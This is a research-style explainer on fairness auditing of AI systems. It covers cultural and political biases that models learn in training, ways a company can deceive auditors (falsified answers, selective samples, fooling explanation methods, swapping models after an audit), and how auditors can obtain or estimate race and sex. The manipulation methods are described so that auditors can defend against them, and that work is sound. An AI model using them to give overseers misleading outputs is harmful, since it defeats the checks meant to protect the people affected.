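The mix of languages in training data is a rough guide to the mix of cultures. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label 5.6 million examples from public datasets. In a large collection of web text, 74% of the Portuguese cultural passages that mentioned a place were about Brazil and 11% were about Portugal. If a developer disclosed only its share of Portuguese text, an auditor would have to guess which country the model had learned about. Cultural content was also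 scarcer in the data for later stages of training. It made up 65% of the web text, 12% of a dataset for teaching models to follow instructions and under 1% of one for teaching reasoning. The exact shares are uncertain because human reviewers often disagreed about what counted as cultural.

More text in a language may not be enough, either. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (Naous and Xu, 2025) found that models handled Arab and Western terms more equally in English than in Arabic. This was partly because many common Arabic terms have several meanings, and the way models split Arabic text into pieces made the problem worse.

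### Where a model picks up its opinions

A model's values and loyalties seem to come largely from alignment training, the later stage of training. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared seven open-weight models before and after this stage. They described disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably. They also swapped the countries' roles to cancel any preference for attackers or defenders. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral on China before alignment training and favoured it at odds of about 18 to 1 afterwards.

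Six of the seven models shifted in the direction associated with their developer's country or region, but that count could be due to chance. Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China, and when it had to explain its reasoning before choosing, its choices divided almost evenly between China and the other country. The French model Mistral favoured France when questioned in French and opposed it when questioned in English, but in English it rarely gave either of the permitted answers, so the comparison is unreliable.

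In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed models step by step through the later part of training. This part usually begins with fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, made it 38 percentage points more likely to take a neutral position on immigration. Fine-tuning on another dataset, Alpaca, hardly changed its neutrality and made it 15 points more likely to support immigration. Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat had this effect because its answers came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. A model can therefore pick up one company's caution through another company's training data, and an auditor who studied only the people who rated the model's answers would miss this.

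At the next stage, those raters, who may be people or other models, compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model towards the preferred ones. Bhatia and colleagues found that training on a standard set of comparisons changed the models' values little, because the preferred and rejected answers mostly expressed similar opinions, though one training method still raised support on climate change by 27 points.

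Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the mix of opinions directly. They took survey questions on which two US groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers, and built training sets in which the first group's share ran from 0% to 100%. They measured the result by

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}$$

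where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of questions on which the model matched each group. Suppose 70% of the training examples follow the Democrats, and the model then matches Democrats on 90 questions and Republicans on 10. Its agreement score is 0.9, so training has amplified the imbalance by 0.2. Liu and colleagues found amplification in all three models and all five training sequences they tested when the models answered directly, and less when the models reasoned first.

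Fine-tuning on balanced examples removed an existing lean, but training on balanced comparisons with a common method called DPO left a strong lean almost unchanged. A developer that hired equal numbers of raters from each group could therefore still have a lopsided model, so an auditor would need to know who the raters were, which training methods were used, and in what order. The auditor would also need to see the raters' instructions, because if they reward answers that avoid taking sides, raters from very different cultures may all choose the same bland answer.

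Later training can also hide what a model has learned. Zahraei and colleagues followed the open model OLMo-3 32B through three stages of training and found that its refusals on sensitive questions rose from 9% to 19% and then 36%. The accuracy of the answers it did give hardly changed between the last two stages. When the models in the study refused, the probabilities they gave each survey answer matched local opinion slightly better than the answers they gave freely (0.718 against 0.690), though the two figures come from different sets of questions. Still, an auditor who counted every refusal as ignorance would probably misjudge some of these models.

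The system prompt can also change how biased a model's answers are. When Bladon and Bent told Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible, its preference for China fell by 56% on one form of the question and 36% on the other. Jeripity Venkata used no system prompt, so the same models could give different advice inside a company's app.

### What developers publish

| Record | What it could explain | Who can see it |
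|---|---|---|
| Training text, by language and place | Missing knowledge of a culture | Anyone, for Olmo; usually only the developer, for commercial models |
| Fine-tuning examples and their sources | Opinions copied from people or other models | Anyone, for Olmo; usually only the developer, for commercial models |
| Raters' countries and instructions | Opinions that raters rewarded | Anyone, for a few research datasets; usually only the developer, for commercial models |
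| System prompt | A lean that the operator added or reduced | The operator, unless it publishes the prompt or users extract it |
| Activations | Whether the model has knowledge that it doesn't use | Anyone, for open-weight models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen |

Olmo's records are unusually detailed. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces a list of the sources of Olmo 3's 2.1 million fine-tuning examples and roughly 150,000 comparisons. WildChat supplied 302,406 of the fine-tuning examples, so an auditor who found Olmo oddly neutral could check those first. Bladon and Bent had the weights of all seven models they studied, but the developers had disclosed too little for them to work out which step of the later training caused the shifts.

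Information about raters is especially scarce. *BA-DPO* (2026) describes MultiPref, with 227 raters, as one of the few public collections that identify which rater made each judgment. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) includes an example from another, PRISM, which lists each person's age, gender, country of birth and country of residence. Such detail could identify somebody, so a company has a fair reason to withhold individual records. But it could publish the number of raters from each country and the instructions it gave them without exposing any rater or the model's weights.

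## Can a company pass a fairness audit with one model and deploy another?

Most of the audits described so far depend on the company's honesty. If the résumé firm knows that an auditor is submitting résumés, it can answer with a fairer model than the one its clients use. It can also switch models after the audit. Both are forms of audit manipulation, which means passing an audit by showing the auditor a model, answers or data that don't reflect what the company deploys.

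The closest real examples come from social media. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) recount a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's Ad Library, a public tool for searching the company's advertisements. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches, and deleted what they returned. This made the platform look cleaner without the cost of checking every advertiser. In another case, critics found that Facebook's recommendation algorithm had behaved differently before and during a study of political polarisation. Such a mismatch doesn't prove intent to deceive, because companies often change their algorithms.

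### Ways to mislead an auditor

Falsifying answers takes surprisingly few changes. If an auditor tolerates a small gap in selection rates, the minimum number of answers that the company must change is

$$m = \lceil (\text{true gap} - \text{tolerated gap}) \times n_{\min} \rceil$$

where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smaller group in the test and the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose an auditor submits 200 résumés from men and 200 from women and tolerates a gap of two percentage points, while the true gap is nine. The firm has to hide seven points, so it changes 14 answers. If only 40 of the 400 résumés came from women, three changes would be enough, because each one would move the women's selection rate by 2.5 points.

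A company that supplies its own records can mislead an auditor without falsifying any of them. If it selected 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women, it could hand over 200 records from each group, including 60 selected people in each. The auditor would calculate a 30% selection rate for both groups, although the true rate for women is 21%. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) describes how to build such a sample so that it also appears representative of the full dataset. It advises auditors to draw the sample themselves and make it large, since a large sample is harder to distort without detection.

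Explanations can mislead too. LIME and SHAP, two common methods of explaining a decision, alter the details of an application and record how the score changes. Many of the altered applications don't resemble real ones, so a company can add a rule that detects them and scores them on experience alone. The explanation then lists only experience, while real applicants' scores still depend on sex. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) cites several attacks on these two methods.

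Finally, a company can answer every query honestly and change its model afterwards. Researchers have turned this version into a precise mathematical problem.

### Which models could the company switch to?

The auditor chooses a set $S$ of at most $B$ people and sees what the audited model, $h^*$, decides about each of them. Later, the company deploys another model, $h'$. The only restriction is that the two must agree on everyone the auditor checked:

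$$h'(x) = h^*(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in S$$

Without this agreement, the auditor could resubmit the same cases and notice the switch.

*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) calls an audit manipulation-proof if every model the company could switch to has a gap close to the auditor's estimate. An audit can produce an accurate estimate and still not be manipulation-proof. Suppose a company never selects women, and an auditor checks a random half of the men. The auditor can estimate the men's selection rate well, but the company can still select or reject all the other men, which can move the gap by up to 0.5.

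Knowing what kind of model the company uses helps the auditor. If the model is a cutoff on years of experience, its answers just below and just above the cutoff determine all the others.

Yan and Zhang designed an auditing strategy based on this idea. The auditor keeps track of every model that fits the answers so far, and chooses each applicant to ask about so that the fewest further queries are needed in the worst case. The auditor stops when the remaining models all have similar gaps. Yan and Zhang proved that no strategy without random choices can guarantee the same accuracy with fewer queries, but working out the best next query takes an impractical amount of computation. Their faster, randomised strategy requires the auditor to train many models of the same type as the company's, which would be very expensive for large models.

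### Why clever queries fail against flexible models

In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) considered a company whose model can produce any combination of decisions. One answer then reveals nothing about the next. They proved that the range of gaps still open to the company is

$$\text{range} = (1 - c_1) + (1 - c_0)$$

where $c_1$ and $c_0$ are the shares of the two groups that the auditor has checked. The gap has a sign here. It runs from −1, when the company selects only women, to 1, when it selects only men, so the range is 2 before the audit starts. Checking 100 of 1,000 men and 100 of 1,000 women reduces it to 1.8.

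The formula depends on how many people the auditor checks in each group, but not on which people, so no black-box strategy can narrow the range more than a random sample of as many people from each group.

Real models have limited flexibility, but large ones can fit almost any set of answers and still predict well elsewhere. For such models, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues proved a weaker result, a minimum range for the gap that again depends only on how many people the auditor checks in each group. In their experiments on three datasets, the auditor checked 10% of the people. With linear models, which add up weighted features, the company had very little room to change the gap on the two larger datasets. With flexible models made of decision trees, the range reached almost 2 on the datasets about income and students' grades but was smaller on the COMPAS data.

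A simple model is therefore much easier to audit, so a regulator could reasonably prefer one. But the auditor can't confirm from outputs alone that the company will keep using it.

### How far could the gap rise?

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much a company could widen an existing gap after the audit. If the auditor checks $B$ people, the gap can still rise by at least

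$$\frac{N - B}{s_{\max}}$$

or by zero if $B$ is larger than $N$. Here $s_{\max}$ is the number of people in the larger group, and $N$ is the number of decisions that the company would reverse to make the gap as wide as possible. For a model that favours men, these are the men it rejected and the women it selected.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the audited model selects 300 men and 250 women, a gap of 0.05. Then $N$ = 950, the 700 men it rejects plus the 250 women it selects. Without an audit, the company could select every man and no women, which would raise the gap by 0.95, to 1. If the auditor checks 200 people, the gap can still rise by (950 − 200) / 1,000 = 0.75, to 0.80.

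The proof has four steps:

1. Selecting one more man raises the gap by 1 divided by the number of men, and rejecting one more woman raises it by 1 divided by the number of women. The company would therefore like to reverse all $N$ decisions.
2. It can't reverse a decision that the auditor has checked.
3. The auditor can check only $B$ people, so at least $N - B$ reversals remain possible.
4. Each of them raises the gap by at least $1/s_{\max}$, which gives the bound.

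The figure of 0.75 assumes the best case for the auditor, who would have to use all 200 checks on rejected men and selected women and so would need to know the decisions before asking for them. A random sample of 100 men and 100 women would include about 70 rejected men and 25 selected women, and the gap could then rise by 0.855. Even with perfect choices, the auditor would have to check 900 of the 2,000 applicants to limit the rise to 0.05.

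This is consistent with the result on random sampling. Checking only rejected men and selected women makes it harder for the company to widen the gap in men's favour but easier to reverse it. The total range is 1.8 either way.

All these figures describe a worst case, in which the company has unlimited computing power, can use any model, and wants the widest possible gap, even if that means selecting every unchecked man and rejecting every unchecked woman. No employer would find such a model useful. A real company would more likely switch models to gain accuracy or profit, and accept whatever gap resulted.

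Verma and colleagues found that the gap rose by substantially less than the bound allows when they limited the company to ordinary models. They searched for the most biased logistic regression or small neural network that agreed with the audited answers. With logistic regression on the COMPAS data, the rise was very small once the auditor had checked more than about 50 people. Checking people close to the model's cutoff instead of a random sample also helped, especially for neural networks, but an auditor needs the model's scores as well as its decisions to find those people.

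### Can an auditor recognise a false answer?

In simulations by Goyal and colleagues, deeper access to a model helped auditors only slightly when they measured a fairness gap, but much more when they tried to detect false answers. The researchers trained 1,500 small classifiers on invented data and had a simulated developer answer each query twice, once honestly and once falsely. For the false answer, the developer reported the model's result on a different input, chosen to get the opposite decision with similar confidence and otherwise resemble the original as closely as possible.

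The researchers measured detection by AUROC, the probability that an auditor rates a random false answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.50 and perfect detection gives 1.

| What the auditor sees | Effect on AUROC |
|---|---|
| The decision only | Stays at about 0.50 |
| Also the raw score | Rises by 0.08 |
| Also the last hidden layer | Rises by 0.06 |
| Also the middle hidden layer | Hardly changes |
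| Also the first hidden layer | Rises by 0.05 |

An auditor who saw only decisions did no better than chance, no matter how many queries they made or how much computing power they had. "Select" is a believable answer for almost any applicant, so the auditor could tell it was false only if they already knew what the model would decide. The first hidden layer probably helps because it is closest to the input and keeps details that later layers lose.

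The increases add up to an AUROC of about 0.69, averaged over numbers of queries and sizes of auditor model, which is well short of reliable detection. However, the developer in this experiment was careful. In a variant, the developer simply used the nearest input with the opposite decision. Those inputs usually lay close to the cutoff, so an auditor who saw the raw score could detect the substitution almost perfectly.

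The developer always reported genuine activations, even if they belonged to another input. Goyal and colleagues expect inventing several layers of activations to be harder than flipping a decision, but they didn't test this. This kind of access also wouldn't reveal a developer who actually ran a fair model for the auditor but used a different one for clients.

### Choosing a convenient model

Even full access to the deployed model may not reveal why the company chose it. Models with the same overall accuracy often disagree about individuals. If a rejected applicant complains, the company could train hundreds of models and present one that also rejects her.

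Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial Multiplicity*, using two datasets on credit, one on income and one on reoffending. They accepted any model whose prediction error was at most 1% higher than that of a model chosen in good faith. Depending on the dataset, they could find a model that reversed the decision for 4.6% to 48.5% of people. They then added more checks, including one that the impact ratio between groups had not become significantly worse, but the range fell only to 3.4% to 35.0%.

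They also edited finished models directly. If a model has enough adjustable constants, a company can reverse the model's decision about one person without changing its decisions about anyone else. The table gives their assessment of when an auditor would discover each practice.

| What the auditor receives | Edited model | Model picked from many |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and outputs | Passes | Passes |
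| Also black-box access | Passes | Passes |
| Also training data and code | Caught | Passes |
| Also a plan for choosing the model, registered in advance | Caught | Caught |

Among 54 laws, regulations, guidance documents and standards, Chou and colleagues found none that required companies to register such a plan. Reversing one decision barely changes a group's selection rate, so these methods undermine individual complaints more than group statistics. Deployed systems change too often for a fixed plan, so Chou and colleagues recommend that companies keep dated versions of their models. An auditor could then check a disputed decision against the version that made it.

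### Knowledge that the company doesn't have

An auditor who already knows some of the right answers can check whether the company's answers are plausible. For example, experienced recruiters could label a set of résumés before the audit. If the company's answers differed from the labels more often than a good model's should, the auditor would suspect manipulation.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues call such knowledge the auditor's prior and proved that it is useless if the company also knows it. The company can then look for answers that pass both tests because they show no gap and stay close enough to the labels. If the auditor relies on a public dataset, the company has the information it needs to cheat in this way.

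If the labels stay private, the company's best option is to remove the gap by changing as few answers as possible. Developers already use the same calculation to make models fairer, but a dishonest company applies the correction only to the auditor's cases.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested these methods on census data about employment and on photographs of celebrities. Companies could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. The researchers then increased the audit from 100 cases to 5,000, with a limit on how many errors the auditor would accept. In the smile-recognition test, the gap a company could hide fell to zero. In the other three tests, which included both employment models, companies could still hide part of the gap however many cases the auditor used.

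Smiles are easy to recognise, so good models make few mistakes and false answers are easy to spot. Hiring is probably more like the harder tasks, since recruiters often disagree about who is qualified. Private labels also fail completely if the labels themselves show no gap, because the company's correction then brings its answers closer to what the auditor expects.

### Hidden and unannounced tests

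An auditor can also mix in a few check cases for which the model's real answer is known, perhaps from an earlier query through the public service. If the company falsifies $m$ of $n$ answers and the auditor has $k$ check cases, the chance of catching at least one false answer is

$$P = 1 - \left(1 - q\,\frac{m}{n}\right)^k$$

where $q$ is the chance that the company fails to recognise a check case. With 14 false answers out of 400 and $q$ = 0.8, five check cases give a 13% chance and 50 give 76%. If the company needs only three false answers because few of the résumés come from women, 50 check cases give just 26%.

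Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues propose keeping the auditor's choice of cases secret. The company answers a large set of cases, say 2,000, and can't change its answers afterwards. The auditor then reads 400 of them by private information retrieval, a cryptographic method of reading database entries without the owner learning which ones. The company reveals no more answers than in an ordinary audit, but to cheat it has to falsify answers across the whole set.

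In Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues' calculations for three datasets, this often roughly doubled the chance of detection, because a company has to falsify a larger share of its answers to be confident of passing on an unknown sample. The calculations assume the company falsifies enough answers to pass with 80% probability, so a company willing to take more risk might falsify fewer. For a group that made up only 8% of one dataset, detection remained very unlikely even with 50 check cases.

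Private retrieval doesn't stop the company from answering all 2,000 cases with a different model from the one its clients use. To detect that, the auditor needs answers from the clients' service without the company knowing who is asking. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues note that auditors currently have to notify platforms in advance. An auditor with an ordinary client's account could submit some of the same résumés before the announced audit and compare the answers. If the two models disagree on 3.5% of résumés, submitting about 85 would give a 95% chance of at least one mismatch.

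To check the deployed model after the audit, the auditor would need new résumés, since a company careful to hide a swap would keep its answers to the old ones unchanged. The auditor would also need to investigate any mismatch, because it could come from a routine update, and some language models answer the same question differently each time. The Ad Library case is a warning against predictable tests, which a company can learn to recognise.

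Ajarra and Basu adapt their auditing method to tolerate some false answers. The adapted method works only if the company corrupts each comparison between groups with a probability below one half, which an auditor cannot enforce.

### Monitoring after deployment

An auditor who keeps counting decisions about real applicants can detect a change in the gap without knowing which model caused it. In the worst case above, a gap of 0.80 would be obvious after a few dozen decisions. Confirming a rise of a few percentage points would take much longer, and a small employer may never have enough applicants.

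Verma and colleagues leave monitoring and repeated audits to future work, so their bound doesn't apply to an auditor who keeps checking. A company could still select which records to hand over. But if it kept dated versions of its model, the auditor could rerun a random sample of the recorded decisions to confirm that the stated version made them. A cryptographic commitment could prevent the company from altering those versions later.

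Monitoring also requires the applicants' sex or race, which companies often don't have.

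## Where does an auditor get data on race, sex and other protected attributes?

To compare selection rates for men and women, an auditor has to know each applicant's sex. Paired tests avoid this problem because the auditor invents the applicants, but any audit of real decisions needs the sex or race of real people, which many companies have never asked for and some aren't allowed to ask for. US law forbids lenders to discriminate by race but also generally bars them from recording an applicant's race unless the loan is a mortgage, as Xin, Hooker and Huang explain in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026).

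A model can discriminate by an attribute even when that attribute is withheld from it. *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?* (Hamman, Chen and Dutta, 2022) gives the example of the Apple Card. Critics said that women received lower credit limits than equally qualified men, although the developers had not explicitly used gender in training.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits companies by default from processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so an employer can usually compare men with women more easily than one ethnic group with another. Companies can process the restricted data if applicants consent, but *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) mentions the argument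 that job seekers can't freely refuse an employer's request because the employer has so much power over them.

Trade secrecy has little to do with this dispute. The private facts concern the applicants, whom disclosure could harm and the audit could help.

### The EU's exception for bias testing

Since 27 July 2026, Article 4a of the EU's AI Act has allowed companies to process special categories of data to detect and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) inserted the article, which allows this only as an exception, where it is strictly necessary. The company must still follow the GDPR, and must also meet six conditions:

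1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
2. The company limits re-use of the data and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, such as replacing names with codes.
3. It controls and documents access, so that only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality can see the data.
4. No other party receives the data or has access to it.
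5. The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why it strictly needed these data and why other data would not have been enough.

The earlier rule, Article 10(5), covered only providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems such as hiring tools. Article 4a keeps the same safeguards but also covers deployers of these systems, such as an employer that uses a hiring tool it bought, as well as providers and deployers of other systems. These additional companies may use the exception only for biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The article doesn't require them to look for bias.

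The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported the extension in principle but feared abuse. In their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026*, they objected that the Commission's draft had weakened "strictly necessary" to "necessary". They also asked for examples of lower-risk systems that would justify using such sensitive data, and wanted the exception limited to sufficiently serious risks. The final text restores "strictly" and gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits. But "a negative impact on fundamental rights" is broad, and companies and data protection authorities will probably disagree about how serious the impact has to be.

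Article 4a may help a company's own staff more than an independent auditor. It authorises providers and deployers, and its fourth condition, read literally, stops the résumé firm from sending applicants' ethnicity to anyone else. It is unclear whether an auditor working under contract on the firm's premises would count as another party. The fifth condition also makes audits harder to repeat, because the firm may have deleted the data by the time someone doubts the result.

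### Asking people

The simplest method is a voluntary survey, but the people who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose a firm selects 300 of 1,000 White applicants and 210 of 1,000 Black applicants, then asks everyone to state their race. Only one in twenty rejected Black applicants answers, compared with one in ten of all other applicants. The firm gets answers from 30 selected and 70 rejected White applicants, and from 21 selected and about 40 rejected Black applicants. Among those who answered, the selection rate is 30% for White applicants and about 34% for Black applicants, so the system appears to favour Black applicants even though it actually selected 30% of White applicants and 21% of Black applicants.

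Only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have stated their race or ethnicity in its survey, according to *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026). LinkedIn's researchers tried to correct statistically for differences between members who answered and those who didn't. The corrected results showed the right direction of bias, but its size was hard to estimate, and the researchers would have had to recalibrate the correction for every system they tested.

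More people might answer questions about their race, sex and other protected attributes if their data were better protected. Researchers described one form of protection, secure multiparty computation, to job seekers in Europe. The hiring company and a third party each hold a scrambled part of an applicant's data. Together they compute results for whole groups without either seeing the individual's answers. The researchers recruited 833 people through the survey platform Prolific, including 300 whom they sought out because the first participants were mostly White. They analysed 795 responses after excluding people who rushed or failed an attention check.

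Participants made five choices between two versions of the scheme, each time with the option of rejecting both. They then ranked the scheme's seven features by importance and rated the options for each feature. They ranked privacy protection first and payment near the bottom, but payment had the most influence on their choices, with 23.6% of the total weight, compared with 15.1% for privacy protection.

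| Feature | Option | Average acceptance (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | None | 40 |
| | $1 gift card | 59 |
| | $5 gift card | 80 |
| Who stores the data | Specialised commercial company | 57 |
| | Non-profit organisation | 73 |
| | Research centre | 77 |
| Who monitors fairness | Company that develops hiring systems | 64 |
| | Auditing agency or regulator | 74 |
| Protection | Anonymise and encrypt | 76 |
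| | Also split the data between parties | 86 |
| Data requested | Demographic data only | 67 |
| | Also hiring decisions and qualifications | 75 |

These are average ratings, not the percentages of people who would take part. Participants rated the scheme higher when it asked for more data, and He and colleagues suggest that they may have thought their data would then contribute more to fairness. Non-White participants were more accepting of basic protection than White participants (80 versus 74), which is encouraging for audits that need data on minorities.

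But the choices were hypothetical, and nearly three quarters of the participants had a university-level education. Payment could also skew the sample by age. Participants under 45 rated the $5 gift card higher than older participants did (81 vs. 74) and rated taking part without payment lower (39 vs. 46).

### Guessing race from a surname and an address

When US researchers and regulators don't have people's stated race, they often estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It uses two numbers for each racial group $k$, both from census tables. The first, $n_k$, is the share of people with the person's surname who belong to the group. The second, $a_k$, is the share of the whole group that lives in the person's area. The method multiplies the two and divides by the total for all groups:

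$$\text{probability of group } k = \frac{n_k\,a_k}{\sum_j n_j\,a_j}$$

The figures below are invented.

| Group | Share of people with this surname | Members living in the area, per 10,000 in the whole group | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 | 25% |
| Black | 0.25 | 8 | 2.00 | 71% |
| Other | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 | 4% |

The products add up to 2.80, and dividing each by this total gives the probabilities. The surname alone suggests that the applicant is White, but the address makes it more likely that they are Black. If the area were home to 4 of every 10,000 White people and 1 of every 10,000 Black people, an applicant with the same surname would have an 89% probability of being White.

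The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race, which isn't quite true because relatives often live near each other. A common variant also uses first names. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (Dasanaike, 2026) tested this variant on the voter files of six southern US states, where more than 38 million people had stated their race.

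| Stated race | Women classified correctly | Men classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| White | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| Black | 77.8% | 76.0% |
| Hispanic | 79.0% | 85.8% |
| Asian | 55.2% | 64.8% |

Marriage explains much of the difference between women and men. If an Asian woman takes a White husband's surname, the formula is likely to classify her as White. In North Carolina, Dasanaike could look up women's earlier surnames. Among Asian women who shared a surname with a partner of another race, using the earlier surname raised accuracy from 13.5% to 40.1%. An auditor who used BISG to look for bias against Asian women would therefore fail to identify many of them as Asian.

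The method is also hard to use outside the US, since few countries have the necessary tables of surnames by race, as *ℓBISG* (2026) points out. Surnames and addresses also reveal almost nothing about disability.

### What wrong guesses do to the measured gap

Suppose 9,000 White and 1,000 Black applicants apply, and the system selects 30% of the White applicants and 21% of the Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.70. The auditor has to guess each applicant's race, and wrongly puts 10% of White applicants in the Black group and 20% of Black applicants in the White group.

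| Guessed group | Who is in it | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 8,100 White, 200 Black | 2,472 | 29.8% |
| Black | 900 White, 800 Black | 438 | 25.8% |

The auditor guessed race correctly for 89% of the applicants, but the measured gap is four points instead of nine. The measured ratio is 0.87, so a system that fails the four-fifths benchmark appears to pass. More than half the people guessed to be Black are White, because the White group is so large that wrong guesses about even a small share of it involve many people.

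If wrong guesses have nothing to do with who gets selected, then with two groups

$$\text{measured gap} = \text{true gap} \times (q_1 + q_0 - 1)$$

where $q_1$ and $q_0$ are the shares of each guessed group that really belong to it. Here they are 0.976 and 0.471, so the auditor sees only 45% of the true gap. Xin and colleagues derive a general version for regression analysis, in which the estimate for each guessed group is a weighted mixture of the true effects for all groups.

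Wrong guesses can also exaggerate a gap if they are related to who gets selected. *STRATA* (2025) cites research showing that BISG often misclassifies members of racial minorities in affluent neighbourhoods as White. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 Black applicants live in such areas, and the system selects 37% of them but only 17% of the other 800. If the auditor counts these 200 as White and makes no other mistakes, the measured selection rates are 30.2% for White applicants and 17% for Black applicants, a gap of 13 percentage points instead of the true nine.

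Xin and colleagues report that two studies of mortgage data found that BISG tended to exaggerate racial gaps, while a study of loan approvals found that it understated them. *STRATA* reports that the measured gap in small-business loan approvals was off by up to 43%. US regulators nevertheless used BISG estimates in enforcement cases against car lenders, starting with Ally Bank in 2013, and critics questioned whether guesses about race could justify such serious consequences. Draft rules for insurers in Colorado also provide for inferring race this way.

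Some auditors use the probabilities as weights instead of assigning each person to one group. The applicant in the first example would count as 0.25 of a White person and 0.71 of a Black person. This doesn't solve the problem either. If every applicant had a 50% probability of belonging to each of two groups, both weighted selection rates would equal the overall rate, and the gap would be zero however biased the system was. Xin and colleagues cite a proof that inferred membership generally can't determine the exact gap, only a range of possible gaps. An auditor who has to rely on guesses should report that range.

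### How a fairness figure can reveal one person's group

Even if the records are accurate and nobody outside the company sees them, the published result can reveal a person's protected attribute. Suppose an audit finds that a system selected 18 of 60 applicants without a disability and 8 of 40 with one. The company publishes the gap in selection rates, which is 30% − 20% = 10 percentage points. Sam, whom the system rejected, then has the company delete his record, and the company publishes the recalculated gap.

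| Sam's group | Selection rates after the deletion | New gap |
|---|---|---|
| No disability | 18/59 = 30.5% and 8/40 = 20.0% | 10.5 points |
| Disability | 18/60 = 30.0% and 8/39 = 20.5% | 9.5 points |

Anyone who knows that Sam was the rejected applicant who left can tell from the new figure whether he has a disability. Rounding to whole points wouldn't hide it here, because the gaps of 10.51 and 9.49 round to 11 and 9.

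Hamman and colleagues show how developers could deliberately use bias measurements to learn a person's race. In some financial companies, the developers can't see applicants' race, but a compliance team can, and it tells the developers the gap in selection rates between groups for each model. The developers could submit two models that make the same decisions, except that only the second selects a particular person. If that person belongs to the advantaged group, which has $N_1$ members, the gap rises by $1/N_1$. Otherwise it falls by $1/N_0$, where $N_0$ is the size of the other group. One model is enough if it selects only that person.

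The developers could work out everyone's group by repeating this. If one group is small, they need far fewer queries than there are people in the dataset. Encrypting the records during the calculation doesn't prevent this, because the answers reveal people's groups. Hamman and colleagues ask whether answering enough of these queries would break the rules that keep race hidden from the developers.

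### Adding noise, and what it costs small groups

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can depend on one person. The company adds random noise to its figures so that they would look much the same without that person's record. Let $D$ be the dataset with Sam's record and $D'$ the dataset without it. A randomised procedure $M$ for producing the figures is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every set of results $T$,

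$$P[M(D) \in T] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D') \in T]$$

and the same holds with $D$ and $D'$ swapped, for any person in Sam's place. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, no result can be more than 1.65 times as likely with Sam's record as without it.

A company can do this by counting the applicants in each combination of group and decision, then adding noise to every count before calculating the rates. Each person changes only one count, by one, so Laplace noise with an average size of $1/\varepsilon$ is enough. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the average is two people. The table shows how far noise in the number selected would typically move a group's selection rate, ignoring noise in the number rejected.

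| People in the group | $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | $\varepsilon = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.02 points | 0.2 points |
| 1,000 | 0.2 points | 2 points |
| 100 | 2 points | 20 points |
| 40 | 5 points | 50 points |

For the 40 applicants with a disability, noise of five points easily hides the half-point change that exposed Sam, but it also hides much of the ten-point gap that the audit was supposed to measure. Adding noise to protect privacy reduces accuracy most for small groups, whose members are the easiest to identify.

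In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two models, which predicted reoffending in Georgia and health insurance coverage in New York. Noisy counts gave reliable results with 1,000 people at an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.5, and with more than 5,000 people at 0.05. Small samples caused errors even without noise. When the true gap was seven points, over 10% of samples of 1,000 people, and 25% of samples of 500, pointed to bias against the wrong group. Some of this variation came from retraining the model for each repetition.

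Counts also have an advantage over individual records, because removing details from records to protect people made the simulated audits much less reliable. Zaccour and colleagues mention a 2021 Dutch investigation of an algorithm for detecting childcare benefit fraud. The investigators had only counts of past decisions, but their analysis later served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government.

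If a company adds noise to the gap itself, the standard method has to allow for the worst case, a group so small that one person could change the gap by about 50 percentage points. For groups of 600 and 400 at $\varepsilon = 1$, it would add noise averaging 50 points, which makes the figure useless. Hamman and colleagues' method adjusts the noise to the actual group sizes. For the same groups, it would add less than 2.5 points half the time, though it occasionally adds far more. For groups of 60 and 40, even this method would typically add about 25 points.

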